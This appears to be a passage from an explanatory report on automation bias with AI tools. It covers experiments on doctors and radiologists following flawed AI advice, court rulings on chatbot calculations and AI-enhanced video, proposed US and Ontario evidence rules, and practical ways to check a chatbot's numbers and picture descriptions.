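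Steyvers and colleagues also tested whether the form of an explanation affects how much people trust it. They had the models write nine versions of each explanation, with three lengths and three levels of certainty, and showed them to another 179 people. For GPT-3.5, long explanations typically had 115 words and short ones 34. The shortest versions typically had nine words and stated only the answer and the level of certainty, as in "I am not sure that the answer is [A]".

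Adding a hundred words of explanation made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They scored 54 per cent with the long explanations and 57 per cent with bare statements on the same pairwise measure, where 50 per cent is chance. That difference is too small to show that the long explanations did harm.

The evidence that people find precise numbers more persuasive is less direct. O'Brien and colleagues cite studies of spreadsheet users, from before language models, in which people were far more likely to accept a wrong value as correct than to reject a correct one. Watching a spreadsheet produce values also made people more confident in it, even when nothing indicated whether the values were right. These results suggest that people can be persuaded by a number because it looks computed, but they don't establish that people find "40.77 metres" more persuasive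 than "about 41 metres".

Fluency is also hard to separate from an answer's other features. Shao's *New sources of inaccuracy?* proposes that a fluent, authoritative tone makes hallucinations believable, but calls this speculative and asks for experiments. *Augmentation or erosion?* likewise considers it plausible that fluent models make automation bias worse, but found no study that tested this directly.

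### Why people stop checking

Not checking can be reasonable when errors are rare. Suppose that a check takes two minutes and always finds the error, and that a missed error takes 30 minutes to repair (invented figures). If 10 per cent of answers are wrong, each check prevents an average of three minutes of repairs, so checking every answer saves time. If only 1 per cent are wrong, the average falls to 18 seconds, and a user saves time by no longer checking every answer.

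Checking saves more time when an undetected error does much more damage. If such an error wastes 100 hours, each check saves an hour on average, even when only 1 per cent of answers are wrong.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people are more likely to defer to an AI when its output is harder to verify. But the experiments described above don't show that people check less as a tool becomes more accurate, because the advice in them was often or nearly always wrong. Experience with a tool can also make people more careful. O'Brien and colleagues cite a study in which first-time users of Copilot, a programming assistant, overrelied on it more often than experienced users did. The experienced users may have seen it fail often enough to stay alert.

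If checking does decline, a better tool can still leave its users with fewer wrong answers. The number of errors that pass in 1,000 answers is

1,000 × (1 − a) × (1 − c)

where a is the tool's accuracy and c is the share of its errors that the user catches. Here are two invented cases:

| | 90% accurate tool | 99% accurate tool |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 100 | 10 |
| Share of errors the user catches | 50% | 2% |
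| Errors that pass | 50 | 9.8 |

With the more accurate tool, about a fifth as many errors go unnoticed, although its user has almost stopped checking. If that user didn't check at all, 10 errors would go unnoticed. A user of the other tool would have to catch more than 90 of its 100 errors to miss fewer. The 99 per cent tool is clearly the better choice for everyday questions, where the total number of mistakes is what matters.

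But 98 per cent of that tool's errors now get past the user. This matters when one error can injure someone. If the answers are drug doses, about ten patients in 1,000 will get a wrong one, and a hospital that relies on its doctors to catch these errors will catch only one in 50. If the doctors still caught 90 per cent, only about one patient in 1,000 would get a wrong dose.

The comparison also assumes that both tools' errors are equally harmful. If the more accurate tool's errors are on average more than about five times as harmful as the other's (50 / 9.8 = 5.1), it will do more damage overall.

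### Does expertise protect?

Experts can resist wrong advice better than beginners, but many still follow it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested category on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

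| Experience of the radiologist | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The least and most experienced radiologists differed in accuracy by less than three percentage points when the AI's suggestions were right, but by almost 26 points when they were wrong. A hospital that looked only at cases where the AI was right might conclude that experience hardly matters. Even the most experienced radiologists misread more than half of the cases where the AI was wrong. These figures don't predict error rates in a real clinic, because a product that was wrong in 30 per cent of cases would probably not stay in use for long.

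*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial from the summer of 2025 in which 44 doctors in Pakistan each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with optional advice from the chatbot GPT-4o. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half received the chatbot's normal recommendations. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

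Three doctors marked the answers without knowing which group they came from. The average score was 84.9 per cent with normal advice and 73.3 per cent with the flawed advice, a gap of 14.0 points after statistical adjustment. Only half the cases contained an error, so if both groups did equally well on the others, the gap on the flawed cases was about 28 points. About 70 per cent of the doctors chose to consult the chatbot, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*, so the average may include scores from doctors who never saw the errors.

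Flawed AI advice may be worse than none. The trial couldn't test this because it had no group without AI, but another study suggests it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals in which correct recommendations greatly improved decisions, but wrong ones reduced accuracy below what people achieved without help. The same review reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agreed with wrong outputs more often.

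Doctors can also give good advice too little weight. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' reasoning, although the model did well on its own.

Evidence from real consultations is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared doctors' notes from consultations with and without a chatbot's assessment. A program trained to tell the two sets apart did little better than chance, and diagnoses, tests and treatment plans didn't differ significantly, so the doctors apparently didn't copy the chatbot. But the study compared consultations in general, so it doesn't show what happens when the chatbot is wrong.

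Expertise should help most when it lets someone judge the case independently. A radiologist who examines a mammogram before reading the AI's suggestion can compare the two, but one who reads the suggestion first may look for signs that support it. Expertise helps much less when the specialist has only the AI's report, because a consistent report on the wrong scan can look medically sound.

A lay person may do better than an expert in that situation. If an AI report describes a normal appendix in a patient whose appendix was removed years ago, a radiologist who sees only the report has no reason to object, but the patient knows immediately that something is wrong. In the conversation about numbers that add up to 389, the user didn't need to know programming to see that 6 wasn't on their list. Steven Grove didn't need training in face recognition to know that he hadn't been in Minnesota.

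These examples involve facts that the lay person happens to know. None of the experiments above had lay people and experts judge the same errors, so they can't show how often this happens.

### What warnings and explanations achieve

A general warning may have little effect. O'Brien and colleagues cite a study in which beginning programmers assumed code from a language model was correct even after being told it might contain bugs. Many chatbots display a line such as "AI may make mistakes", but Shao wrote in 2025 that the effect of such disclaimers on public trust was unknown. The Pakistani trial shows that doctors can still miss AI errors after 20 hours of training. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may still have helped.

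Paying people for accuracy helps somewhat. In the experiment where Marcoccia and colleagues explained the payments once, people consulted the AI on an average of 4.93 of six questions, compared with 5.44 without payments, and their share of correct answers rose from 10 to 17 per cent. When Shaw and Nave combined payments with feedback after every puzzle, a faulty chatbot still lowered accuracy.

Prompts meant to make people think before they accept an AI's work can backfire. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested such prompts, and the group whose prompts concerned assumptions judged the AI's responses least accurately. Familiarity with generative AI didn't significantly predict who did well.

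The effect of an explanation depends on its form. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* compared three kinds of output from GPT-4 for doctors who were diagnosing radiology cases. HealthManagement's *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* gives the results:

| What the doctors received | Accuracy compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 12.2 points higher |
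| Standard answer | 5.0 points higher, not clearly different |
| List of possible diagnoses | 2.5 points higher, not clearly different |

Step-by-step reasoning may help because a doctor can compare each step with the image. But these averages include both cases where GPT-4 was right and cases where it was wrong, so the improvement could come from doctors accepting more good advice rather than catching more errors. Other studies of AI explanations have had mixed results, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

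Telling people how reliable a particular answer is seems more promising. Steyvers and colleagues reanalyzed their results using only the explanations whose wording matched the model's confidence, such as "I am not sure" when its confidence was low. People who saw these explanations were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But they didn't answer the multiple-choice questions more accurately, because knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't supply the right one, though outside an experiment they could look it up.

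He and colleagues designed two scores that people who can't see the picture can use to judge a model's explanation. For the first, GPT-4o turns the visual details in the explanation into yes-or-no questions and checks them against the picture. The score is the share of details it confirms, which was 0.50 for the photograph with the clock.

The second measures whether the explanation rules out the other answers:

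score = support for the chosen answer / total support for all the answers

The explanation for the clock photograph supported "noon" at 0.98 but also "afternoon" at 0.72, which gave a score of 0.57. Multiplying this score by the other one gives about 0.29, which is a good reason to doubt the answer.

The researchers asked people to judge 100 answers about everyday photographs without seeing the pictures, and collected about 300 judgements for each type of display. Adding the combined score to the explanation raised the accuracy of these judgements by 11.1 percentage points. People believed wrong answers less often (by 15.4 points) and rejected right answers less often (by 5.3 points), so the score hadn't just made them more suspicious of every answer. They also did better than people who were given random scores in the same layout. The accuracy figures leave out "unsure" replies, and the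 researchers still want tests with blind and partially sighted people.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) reports a trial of a similar display with 72 doctors who had AI training. They evaluated six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half the doctors also saw a note about ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests and, for each case, a numerical rating with a green, amber or red light. The rating was the average from three language models of different families. Doctors who saw the display scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who did not (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

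The trial doesn't separate the effect of the general note from that of the lights. It may also make the lights look more useful than they would be in practice, because the researchers inserted the errors themselves and the rating models were not especially likely to make the same mistakes. A real error could get a green light, since Ran and colleagues found that models from different developers sometimes agree on a wrong answer.

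## How have courts treated AI calculations and AI-enhanced images?

In a lawsuit, each side has a strong reason to look for errors in the other's evidence and can question the experts who produced it. The rulings below all concern AI use that someone noticed and challenged, so they don't show how often AI output reaches a judge or jury unnoticed.

### A damages claim checked with Copilot

In *Matter of Weber*, Schopf (2024) ruled on a dispute over a family trust in Saratoga County, New York. The beneficiary claimed that his aunt, who managed the trust, should have sold a house in the Bahamas years before she did. His damages expert, Charles Ranson, estimated what the trust would have earned if she had sold the house in 2004 and invested $250,000 in a Vanguard index fund. He cross-checked his calculations with Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot. At the hearing, he couldn't recall what he had typed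 into Copilot, name the sources it had relied on, or explain how it arrives at an answer.

Using a court computer, Judge Schopf asked Copilot what $250,000 invested in the fund on 31 December 2004 would have been worth on 31 January 2021. It returned $949,070.97, which differed from Ranson's figure. The same question on two other court computers returned $948,209.63 and a little more than $951,000. Schopf accepted that the differences were small, but held that any variation called into question Copilot's reliability as a source of evidence.

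The correct method leaves no room for variation. The fund had a definite return in each of the 193 months, and the final value, with dividends reinvested, is

250,000 × (1 + r₁) × (1 + r₂) × … × (1 + r₁₉₃)

where r₁ is the return in the first month, r₂ the return in the second, and so on. A spreadsheet with those returns gives the same answer on every computer. Since Copilot gave three answers, at least two of them were wrong to the cent.

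The three answers differ by about $2,800, or 0.3 per cent, which would rarely matter in a damages claim. They could also all be wrong by a much larger amount, because three runs of one chatbot can share a mistake. The opinion doesn't include a calculation from the fund's actual returns, which would have shown how accurate the answers were. The computers themselves probably didn't cause the differences, since sampling or different web sources could have produced the same spread on a single machine.

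Schopf also asked Copilot whether its calculations were reliable enough for use in court, and it replied that experts should always verify them first. He took this as a sign that its developers recognise the need for human supervision. The reply is weak evidence of that, because models describe their own workings poorly and Copilot had answered "you bet" when he asked whether it was reliable.

### The expert's other mistakes

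Schopf had rejected Ranson's damages figures before turning to Copilot. Ranson had cited an outdated version of the law on trustees' investments, and he admitted he hadn't considered the difference between lost capital and lost profit, the two measures of damages in dispute. He left out the $485,000 the house eventually sold for. He also testified that the standard analysis, which meant going through about 216 monthly statements, would have cost too much.

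The most basic error was the start date. Ranson counted from the end of 2004, but the court treated the trust as responsible for the house only from 25 January 2008. Copilot's first answer implies growth of about 8.65 per cent a year. At that steady rate, $250,000 invested in January 2008 would have grown to roughly $736,000 by January 2021, $213,000 less than Copilot's answer. The real fund didn't grow steadily, but the wrong start date clearly mattered far more than the $2,800 difference between the three computers' answers. Copilot couldn't have detected the error from the question, which already contained the wrong date.

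The beneficiary would have lost anyway, because Schopf found that he hadn't proved any breach of duty by his aunt. The result therefore didn't depend on the part of the opinion that drew attention. In that part, Schopf held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before introducing it, and that such evidence should go through a hearing on whether specialists generally accept the method. Ranson had insisted that his field accepts the use of AI for expert reports, but he couldn't name a publication to support this.

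Schopf contrasted this with *People v. Wakefield*, in which New York's highest court accepted software that analyses DNA. Experts had explained its mathematical formulas and process, and scientific journals had published peer-reviewed articles on it. A court can therefore accept a complicated program if somebody has explained and tested it.

*Expert Witness Used Generative AI to Prepare His Report*, on Eric Goldman's blog, criticises the special rule for AI. An expert who calculates returns in a spreadsheet probably has to hand it over so that the other side can check its assumptions, and on this view an expert who uses a chatbot should hand over the prompts for the same reason. The criticism fits the facts well, because the ordinary duty to show one's work would have exposed both the missing prompts and the wrong start date, an error that had nothing to do with AI.

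### An axe handle and a cryptocurrency

In two federal cases, the court's treatment of an expert who had used a chatbot depended on what the expert used it for. In *Ferlito v. Harbor Freight Tools* (2025), a man sued over a splitting maul, a heavy kind of axe, whose head had come off. His expert wrote a report on how the manufacturer should have fixed the head to the handle, then asked ChatGPT the same question and got an answer that agreed with his. The judge let him testify, reasoning that a query made after the report was finished was unlikely to have affected his judgement. ChatGPT's agreement added little support to his opinion.

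In *In re Celsius Network* (2023), a New York bankruptcy case, an expert on the value of the company's cryptocurrency had an AI system write his entire report. It produced 172 pages within 72 hours. The judge excluded the report, which gave almost no sources for its facts and methods, repeated paragraphs, and incorrectly described the trading period behind the valuation.

Ranson falls between the two, since he had made his own calculations but presented Copilot's answer as support for them. In all three cases, the judges asked whether the expert could account for the result, which is easier for a court to decide than whether the result was correct. None of the rulings rests on a finding that an AI got a particular calculation wrong. According to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026), only a handful of courts have addressed which of an expert's prompts and AI-related working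 papers can enter the record.

### The enhanced video in *Washington v. Puloka*

Joshua Puloka stood trial for killing three people in a 2021 shooting outside a bar near Seattle. He said he had fired in self-defence. A bystander had filmed about ten seconds of the shooting on an iPhone, and the jury was going to see that video. Puloka's lawyers also wanted to show a version enhanced with Topaz Video AI, a commercial program, but the prosecution objected.

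The defence expert had worked with video since 1993. According to KING 5's *Judge blocks use of AI-enhanced video*, he described himself as a videographer and filmmaker without forensic training, and he used AI because the original had low resolution and a lot of motion blur. According to Resch's *When AI Invents the Pixels*, an article for defence lawyers, the expert testified that the program added sharpness and smoother edges, but admitted under cross-examination that he didn't know what videos it had been trained on or whether it used generative AI.

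The prosecution called a certified forensic video analyst, who testified that the program had multiplied the number of pixels by about 16, and that it had added information to the original images and removed some.

If 16 pixels replace each one the camera recorded, about 94 per cent of the pixels in the new picture are additional. Ordinary interpolation to the same size adds just as many, and forensic analysts use it routinely, so the figure of 16 is less damning than it sounds. The analyst's much stronger argument was that independent examiners can repeat and explain interpolation but can't readily do either with a trained upscaler.

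On 29 March 2024, Judge Leroy McCullough excluded the enhanced video. Washington State requires a new scientific method to be generally accepted by the relevant specialists. The outcome depended largely on which specialists counted, because such programs are common in film-making but not in forensic video analysis. McCullough chose the forensic analysts and found that they had not peer-reviewed the program's method, could not reproduce it and did not generally accept it. He also found that the enhanced video used "opaque methods to represent what the AI model 'thinks' should be shown", and that it risked confusing the jury and starting a trial within the trial about how the program worked.

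The jury saw only the original video and convicted Puloka in May 2024. He was sentenced to life without parole that June. Resch reports that no appellate court has reversed the decision on the enhanced video, and that no published American decision has approved video enhanced with generative AI as trial evidence. But a county trial court's ruling doesn't bind other courts, and Puloka's lawyers offered no validation tests. A party with good tests of a particular program on similar footage would have a better case for admitting its video.

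### What judges ask about an expert's method

American courts use two main tests. The older test, from *Frye v. United States* (1923), requires that the method be generally accepted in its field, and it applied in both *Weber* and *Puloka*. Federal courts and most states follow *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993) and Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, under which general acceptance is only one consideration. The judge also considers whether anyone has tested the method, how often it is wrong, whether other specialists have reviewed it, and whether the expert applied it properly to the facts. The party offering the evidence must show that it more likely than not meets these requirements.

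None of the rulings addresses all of these questions for a chatbot's calculation or an upscaled image of a face, but the measurements in earlier sections suggest what the answers would be.

| Question | A chatbot's sum | An upscaled face |
|---|---|---|
| Has anyone tested it? | Yes, but results vary by model and by type of problem | Yes, on pictures whose sharp originals the testers had |
| How often is it wrong? | No single figure: under 1 per cent to over 99 per cent for one model's multiplications | No single figure: it depends on the footage, the tool and the use |
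| Do specialists accept it? | They accept the formula, which is a different matter from the chatbot | Forensic video analysts did not in *Puloka* |
| Can the other side repeat it? | Only with the prompt and the model version, and even then perhaps not exactly | Only with the original, the program, its version and its settings |

Error rates are the hardest thing to establish for both AI calculations and AI-enhanced images. A single error rate averaged over GPT-5.4's multiplications of three-digit and five-digit numbers would mislead a court about its accuracy on either. A test of face enhancement on photographs that researchers damaged artificially may be a poor guide to its error rate on night footage from a doorbell camera.

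A party can replace an AI calculation much more easily than an AI-enhanced image. Ranson could have put the fund's monthly returns into a spreadsheet instead of using Copilot, and nobody would have needed to know how a language model works. But if the original image of a face doesn't show the shape of the chin, no accepted method will recover it, and the honest alternative to upscaling is to show the jury the blurred picture.

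General acceptance can also be a poor guide. If every trust adviser in New York used Copilot, Ranson's method might pass the *Frye* test without becoming any more accurate. *Daubert* works better in that case because judges also consider tests and error rates, though they have to understand both.

### What forensic bodies advise

The analyst in *Puloka* relied on the Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence (SWGDE), whose members include federal, state and local law-enforcement agencies. According to Resch, SWGDE's guidance on resizing treats fixed mathematical interpolation methods as standard because an analyst can document them, repeat them and explain them in court. It cautions against machine-learning programs because it is hard to identify and replicate what they did to a picture. The analyst testified that SWGDE had not endorsed tools like Topaz Video AI for courtroom use.

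The US Department of Justice took a less restrictive position in a December 2024 report. According to Resch, the report recommends testing AI-based forensic tools for demographic bias and documenting their training data. PULSE, a program that turned an image of Barack Obama into one of a white man, is an example of such bias. But a tool that treats all groups equally can still invent facial features.

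Resch advises defence lawyers to demand the original file and a record of every step, including the program's version and settings. He also suggests asking whether the analyst made several attempts and, if so, why they chose the one they used. Repeated attempts can produce quite different faces, as with the masked senators, and a complete log of the chosen attempt wouldn't include the discarded ones.

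### A federal rule for AI evidence

Rule 702 applies to expert witnesses. If a police officer with no technical training prints an AI system's answer to a question and brings it to court, the officer isn't testifying as an expert and nobody can cross-examine the program, so it is unclear whether the answer has to meet any standard of reliability. Proposed Rule 707 would hold the answer to the same standard as an expert's opinion.

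The federal judiciary published a first version of a proposed rule on machine-generated evidence in August 2025. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Meeting Agenda* (2026) lists two hearings and more than 70 written comments on it. In *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, Furman (2026) reports that the committee, which he chairs, decided in May 2026 not to put the rule forward for now and redrafted it for further study. The new draft covers "artificial intelligence" instead of "machine-generated" evidence and would require notice to the other side. An expert would ordinarily have to explain how the system reliably produced its output, but in exceptional cases a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests.

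According to a note attached to the draft, judges should consider whether the training data represents the people in the case, whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, whether independent evaluators have had access to it, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output. They should usually exclude a result if nobody can explain how the system reached it, unless validation studies show a low error rate. That exception could matter for language models, because researchers can only partly trace their inner workings.

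Supporters and opponents disagree about whether the problem exists. Furman reports that the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association, among others, told the committee that parties already present AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. In testimony for a January 2026 hearing, published by U.S. Courts (2026), a witness reported searching the case law and finding no example involving generative AI. Both could be right, because many criminal cases never produce a written ruling on a piece of evidence, and the supporters may have had other kinds of AI in mind, such as face recognition.

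There are also objections to the draft itself. National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* summarises several that concerned the first version:

- It could cover evidence that courts have long admitted routinely, such as location data and surveillance footage.
- It applied only when a party admitted that its evidence came from a machine, so it did nothing about disguised fakes.
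- Technical experts are expensive, which would favour the richer party.

Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) adds that the rule would probably encourage unreliable evidence, presumably because it would give parties a recognised way to offer AI output without a human expert. The committee's redraft greatly limits that option. It also strengthens the cost objection, since a party would now nearly always need an expert.

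The rule wouldn't have changed *Weber*, *Ferlito*, *Celsius* or *Puloka*. All four involved a human expert, and the existing tests were enough to deal with them.

The committee heard from technical experts in Boston on 15 October 2026. According to Baker Botts, they struggled to distinguish AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software. When an AI runs code, for example, ordinary software produces the number, but the AI chose the formula. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) had estimated in May that the rule was more than three years from taking effect in any form. By early November, according to Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026), officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project.

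The committee's separate draft, Rule 901(c), covers pictures and recordings that one side claims are fabricated. The challenger would first need enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that generative AI had fabricated the item in whole or in part. The other side would then have to show that the item was more likely than not authentic. The committee wrote the draft with deepfakes in mind, but the words "in part" could also cover a surveillance photograph that someone had enhanced without disclosing it. The committee is not rushing to adopt the draft, partly because only 15 of 931 judges in a survey had dealt with a deepfake challenge.

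### Ontario's proposal

Ontario, Canada, is closer to having written rules. Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026), by a member of the drafting subcommittee, describes proposed rules for civil cases that were awaiting the attorney general's approval in November 2026. A party offering AI-generated evidence would have to disclose the system, how its developers trained it, and the prompts. If the other side challenged the evidence as inauthentic, the judge would exclude it unless its value as proof outweighed the risk of prejudice.

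Unlike Rule 707, the proposal also covers AI output inside an expert's report. Under it, Ranson would have had to produce the prompts he couldn't remember, and his opponents could have seen the wrong start date in them. Information about training may be harder to obtain, because a trust adviser who uses Copilot cannot find out what data Microsoft and its suppliers trained it on.

The Toronto Lawyers' Association objected that judges could deal with AI evidence under the existing rules, much as Eric Goldman's blog argued about *Weber*. Other lawyers, whose cases regularly involve deepfakes, told the subcommittee that the existing rules were inadequate.

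## How can someone check a result they could not produce themselves?

Most people who get a number or a picture from a chatbot have only a few minutes to check it and no training in the subject. They can still catch many errors, because testing an answer usually takes less knowledge than producing it.

### A ball that lands 82 metres away

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how far the ball from the earlier examples travels when thrown over level ground at 20 metres per second and 45 degrees, and the chatbot answers 82 metres. That is double the correct range without air resistance, which is v²/g, or about 41 metres. The faulty formula 2v² × sin(2θ) / g would produce this error. The table lists checks roughly in order of effort, from a few seconds to perhaps half an hour.

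| Check | Result for 82 metres | Exposes the doubling? |
|---|---|---|
| Units | Both formulas give metres | No |
| Order of magnitude | Tens of metres is believable for a throw | No |
| Rough estimate of the flight | 2.8 seconds at 14 metres per second is about 39 metres | Yes |
| Limiting cases | A flat throw and a vertical throw both give zero | No |
| Changing one input | Twice the speed gives four times the distance | No |
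| Putting the answer back into the equation of motion | The ball is 83 metres underground | Yes |
| Running the program again | 81.5 if the program contains the error, 40.8 if the model invented the result | Sometimes |
| A dedicated projectile calculator | 40.8 metres | Yes |

Dividing speed squared, in m²/s², by g, in m/s², gives metres. A model that left out the square would get 20 / 9.81 = 2.04 seconds, which can't be a distance. But a units check can't reveal an extra factor of 2, because the 2 has no unit.

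Checking the order of magnitude doesn't help either, since few people know offhand whether such a throw goes 41 metres or 82, but a rough estimate does. At 45 degrees, the ball starts out moving upwards and forwards at about 14 metres per second each. Gravity reduces the upward speed by about 10 metres per second every second, so the ball rises for 1.4 seconds, falls for another 1.4, and covers about 39 metres.

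Limiting cases are extreme inputs with an obvious answer. For example, the range is zero for a ball thrown straight up or flat along the ground. The faulty formula passes both tests because twice zero is zero. A formula with sin(θ) in place of sin(2θ) would fail because it gives a range of 41 metres for the vertical throw. A limiting case can expose a wrong constant factor only if the correct answer is a known, nonzero number.

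Changing one input and predicting whether the result will rise or fall has the same weakness, because both formulas give a longer throw on the Moon and a shorter one at lower speed. The check is much better at finding errors in how quantities depend on each other. It would have caught Google's answer about comet 3I, in which removing the Sun's gravity brought the comet closer to the Sun.

To put the answer back, the user needs an equation from a textbook. At 45 degrees, the height of the ball after x metres is

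y = x − g × x² / v²

For x = 82 this gives 82 − 164.9, or about −83 metres, and for x = 40.8 it gives zero. Putting 82 back into the chatbot's formula would only make the wrong answer look right.

The user can also ask for the program and its log, which records what ran and what it returned, and then rerun the program. If the program is right and the model made up the 82, the new result will be 40.8. If the program contains the extra 2, it will return 81.5 every time, and only someone who knows the formula will notice the faulty line.

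A pocket calculator has a similar limit, because it can confirm that 2 × 400 / 9.81 is 81.5 but not that the formula is right. A projectile calculator that takes only the speed and the angle uses its own formula, so its result exposes the error. Trusted databases also provide an independent check, as when an amateur astronomer checked the comet's path with NASA's Horizons service.

The checks that succeed here use separate knowledge of how a ball moves, while those that fail test only the form of the formula. None of them would reveal a condition that the user forgot to mention. If the ball was thrown from a roof, as in the earlier trap example, 41 metres would still pass every check in the table.

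### How much does a plausibility check catch?

In *MedPhysBench*, Nusrat (2026) tested a simple check on medical physics calculations, such as how much radiation a machine should deliver. The check requires no calculation and flags any result outside the range that contains 95 per cent of correct answers to similar problems. It caught 37 per cent of 150 planted errors and flagged 5 per cent of 150 correct results.

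The 37 per cent is probably generous, because 55 per cent of the planted errors changed the result by more than a fifth. One subtler mistake was to leave out a correction for the distance between the radiation source and the patient:

((100 + d) / 100)²

Here d is the depth in centimetres at which the dose is greatest. For d = 1.5 the factor is 1.03, so leaving it out of the calculation results in 3 per cent too much radiation. Across the test's cases the excess ranged from 3.0 to 6.5 per cent. A number that is 3 per cent too high looks normal, and the mistake would affect every patient whose treatment was calculated that way.

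### Checking a claim about a picture

The first step is to find the original file and look at it at full size. Comparing it with an enhanced version quickly reveals a changed shirt or an extra watch, as in the Charlie Kirk pictures, but can't establish what a blurred area contained.

Someone can check an enhanced picture by shrinking it to the original size and comparing the two, much as they would check a solution by putting it back into the equation. This will often show when a chatbot has redrawn the whole scene, but it won't expose a face invented by a good upscaler, because PULSE and similar programs choose faces that match the original when shrunk.

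To check a model's answer about a picture, the user can ask the same question again with a different picture. Asadi and colleagues suggest comparing many answers given with and without the picture, since a model whose answers hardly change isn't basing them on what the picture shows. One unchanged answer is weaker evidence, because the model can also guess the right answer from the question alone.

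The choice of substitute matters a great deal. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, questions with a blank picture, a wrong picture of the same kind (such as someone else's chest X-ray) or an unrelated picture. They also retrained the model on different sets of examples. The table shows how often it answered as if it had the right picture, and how often it refused when it did have the right picture.

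| Extra training | Blank | Same kind | Unrelated | Wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 37.2% | 24.6% | 1.6% |
| Right and blank pictures | 0% | 91.6% | 91.6% | 0% |
| Right, blank and wrong pictures | 0% | 17.0% | 1.4% | 22.2% |

The model in the second row would pass every blank-picture test and still describe the wrong patient's X-ray nine times out of ten. A user should therefore test a model with both a blank picture and a wrong picture of the same kind, such as another patient's X-ray.

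Another quick test is to ask about something known to be absent, such as the colour of a dog in a photograph without one. A model that supplies a colour is guessing. But passing this test gives only limited reassurance. After Ahmed and colleagues trained the same model on a collection that includes questions with false premises about real pictures, it still answered 73.9 per cent of questions about blank or wrong pictures.

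A user can check an enhanced picture by running the tool several times, or trying several tools, and comparing the results. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (2026) makes the comparison systematic by presenting two detailed patches that fit the same coarse patch. One might contain farmland in the middle of a forest, which is unlikely but consistent with every recorded pixel.

If one enhanced version of a number plate ends in 8 and another ends in B, the original image is too unclear to show which is right. Even if every version ends in 8, the tools may share a bias toward 8. An automatic quality score won't settle it either, because *Hallucination Score* found that scores calculated without a sharp original for comparison can't effectively detect invented detail.

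Checking the picture against a second camera or a witness takes the most effort, but it can supply information that the first picture didn't contain. The witness should describe the scene before seeing the AI-enhanced picture, or the description may come from that picture instead of from memory.

### Why asking again is weak evidence

Asking the chatbot a second time takes almost no effort. If it answers 41 metres instead of 82, at least one of its answers is wrong, and the user knows to look further. Getting 82 again is only very weak evidence that 82 is correct.

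*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) examined errors that a model repeats each time it answers the same question. Larger models made fewer inconsistent errors, but repeated errors stayed about as common or became more common.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured how much repetition helps with estimates. They collected 2.51 million answers from 15 open models to 529 questions whose answers can only be estimated. Each error has a part that the model repeats every time it gets that question and a random part that changes from one answer to the next. Averaging removes only the random part. The number of independent answers that N repeated ones are worth is

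N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

where ρ is the share of the variation in errors that comes from the repeated part. Its median was 0.906, so 30 answers from one model were worth 30 / (1 + 29 × 0.906), or about 1.1. Averaging 30 answers typically reduced the error by 1.7 per cent, when answers without the repeated part would have reduced it by at least 74 per cent.

After copies of a model debated their estimates for three rounds, the spread of their answers had shrunk by 93 per cent, but the error they had in common had hardly changed, so they agreed more closely and were still wrong. The models were fairly small and had their reasoning modes off, and there is no exact method for making estimates. Occasional slips in long multiplication are more random, so asking again should help more there.

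Asking a different model is a better check than asking the same one again, but the two models' errors are not independent. Fortuna and Bertalanič put the correlation (ρ) between different models' answers at 0.591, which makes 30 answers worth about 1.7 independent ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often choose the same wrong option, especially if they come from the same developer or are both accurate. In the clearest case among the environmental trap problems described earlier, seven of nine configurations gave the same wrong answer.

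Taking a majority vote among several models can be less accurate than using the best one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but a user cannot tell which one.

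The best models of late 2026 can be good checkers. Nusrat gave 12 models a colleague's calculation to check, sometimes with the working and sometimes with only the result. Five, including GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5, caught at least 96.7 per cent of the planted errors and wrongly flagged at most 4 per cent of the correct calculations.

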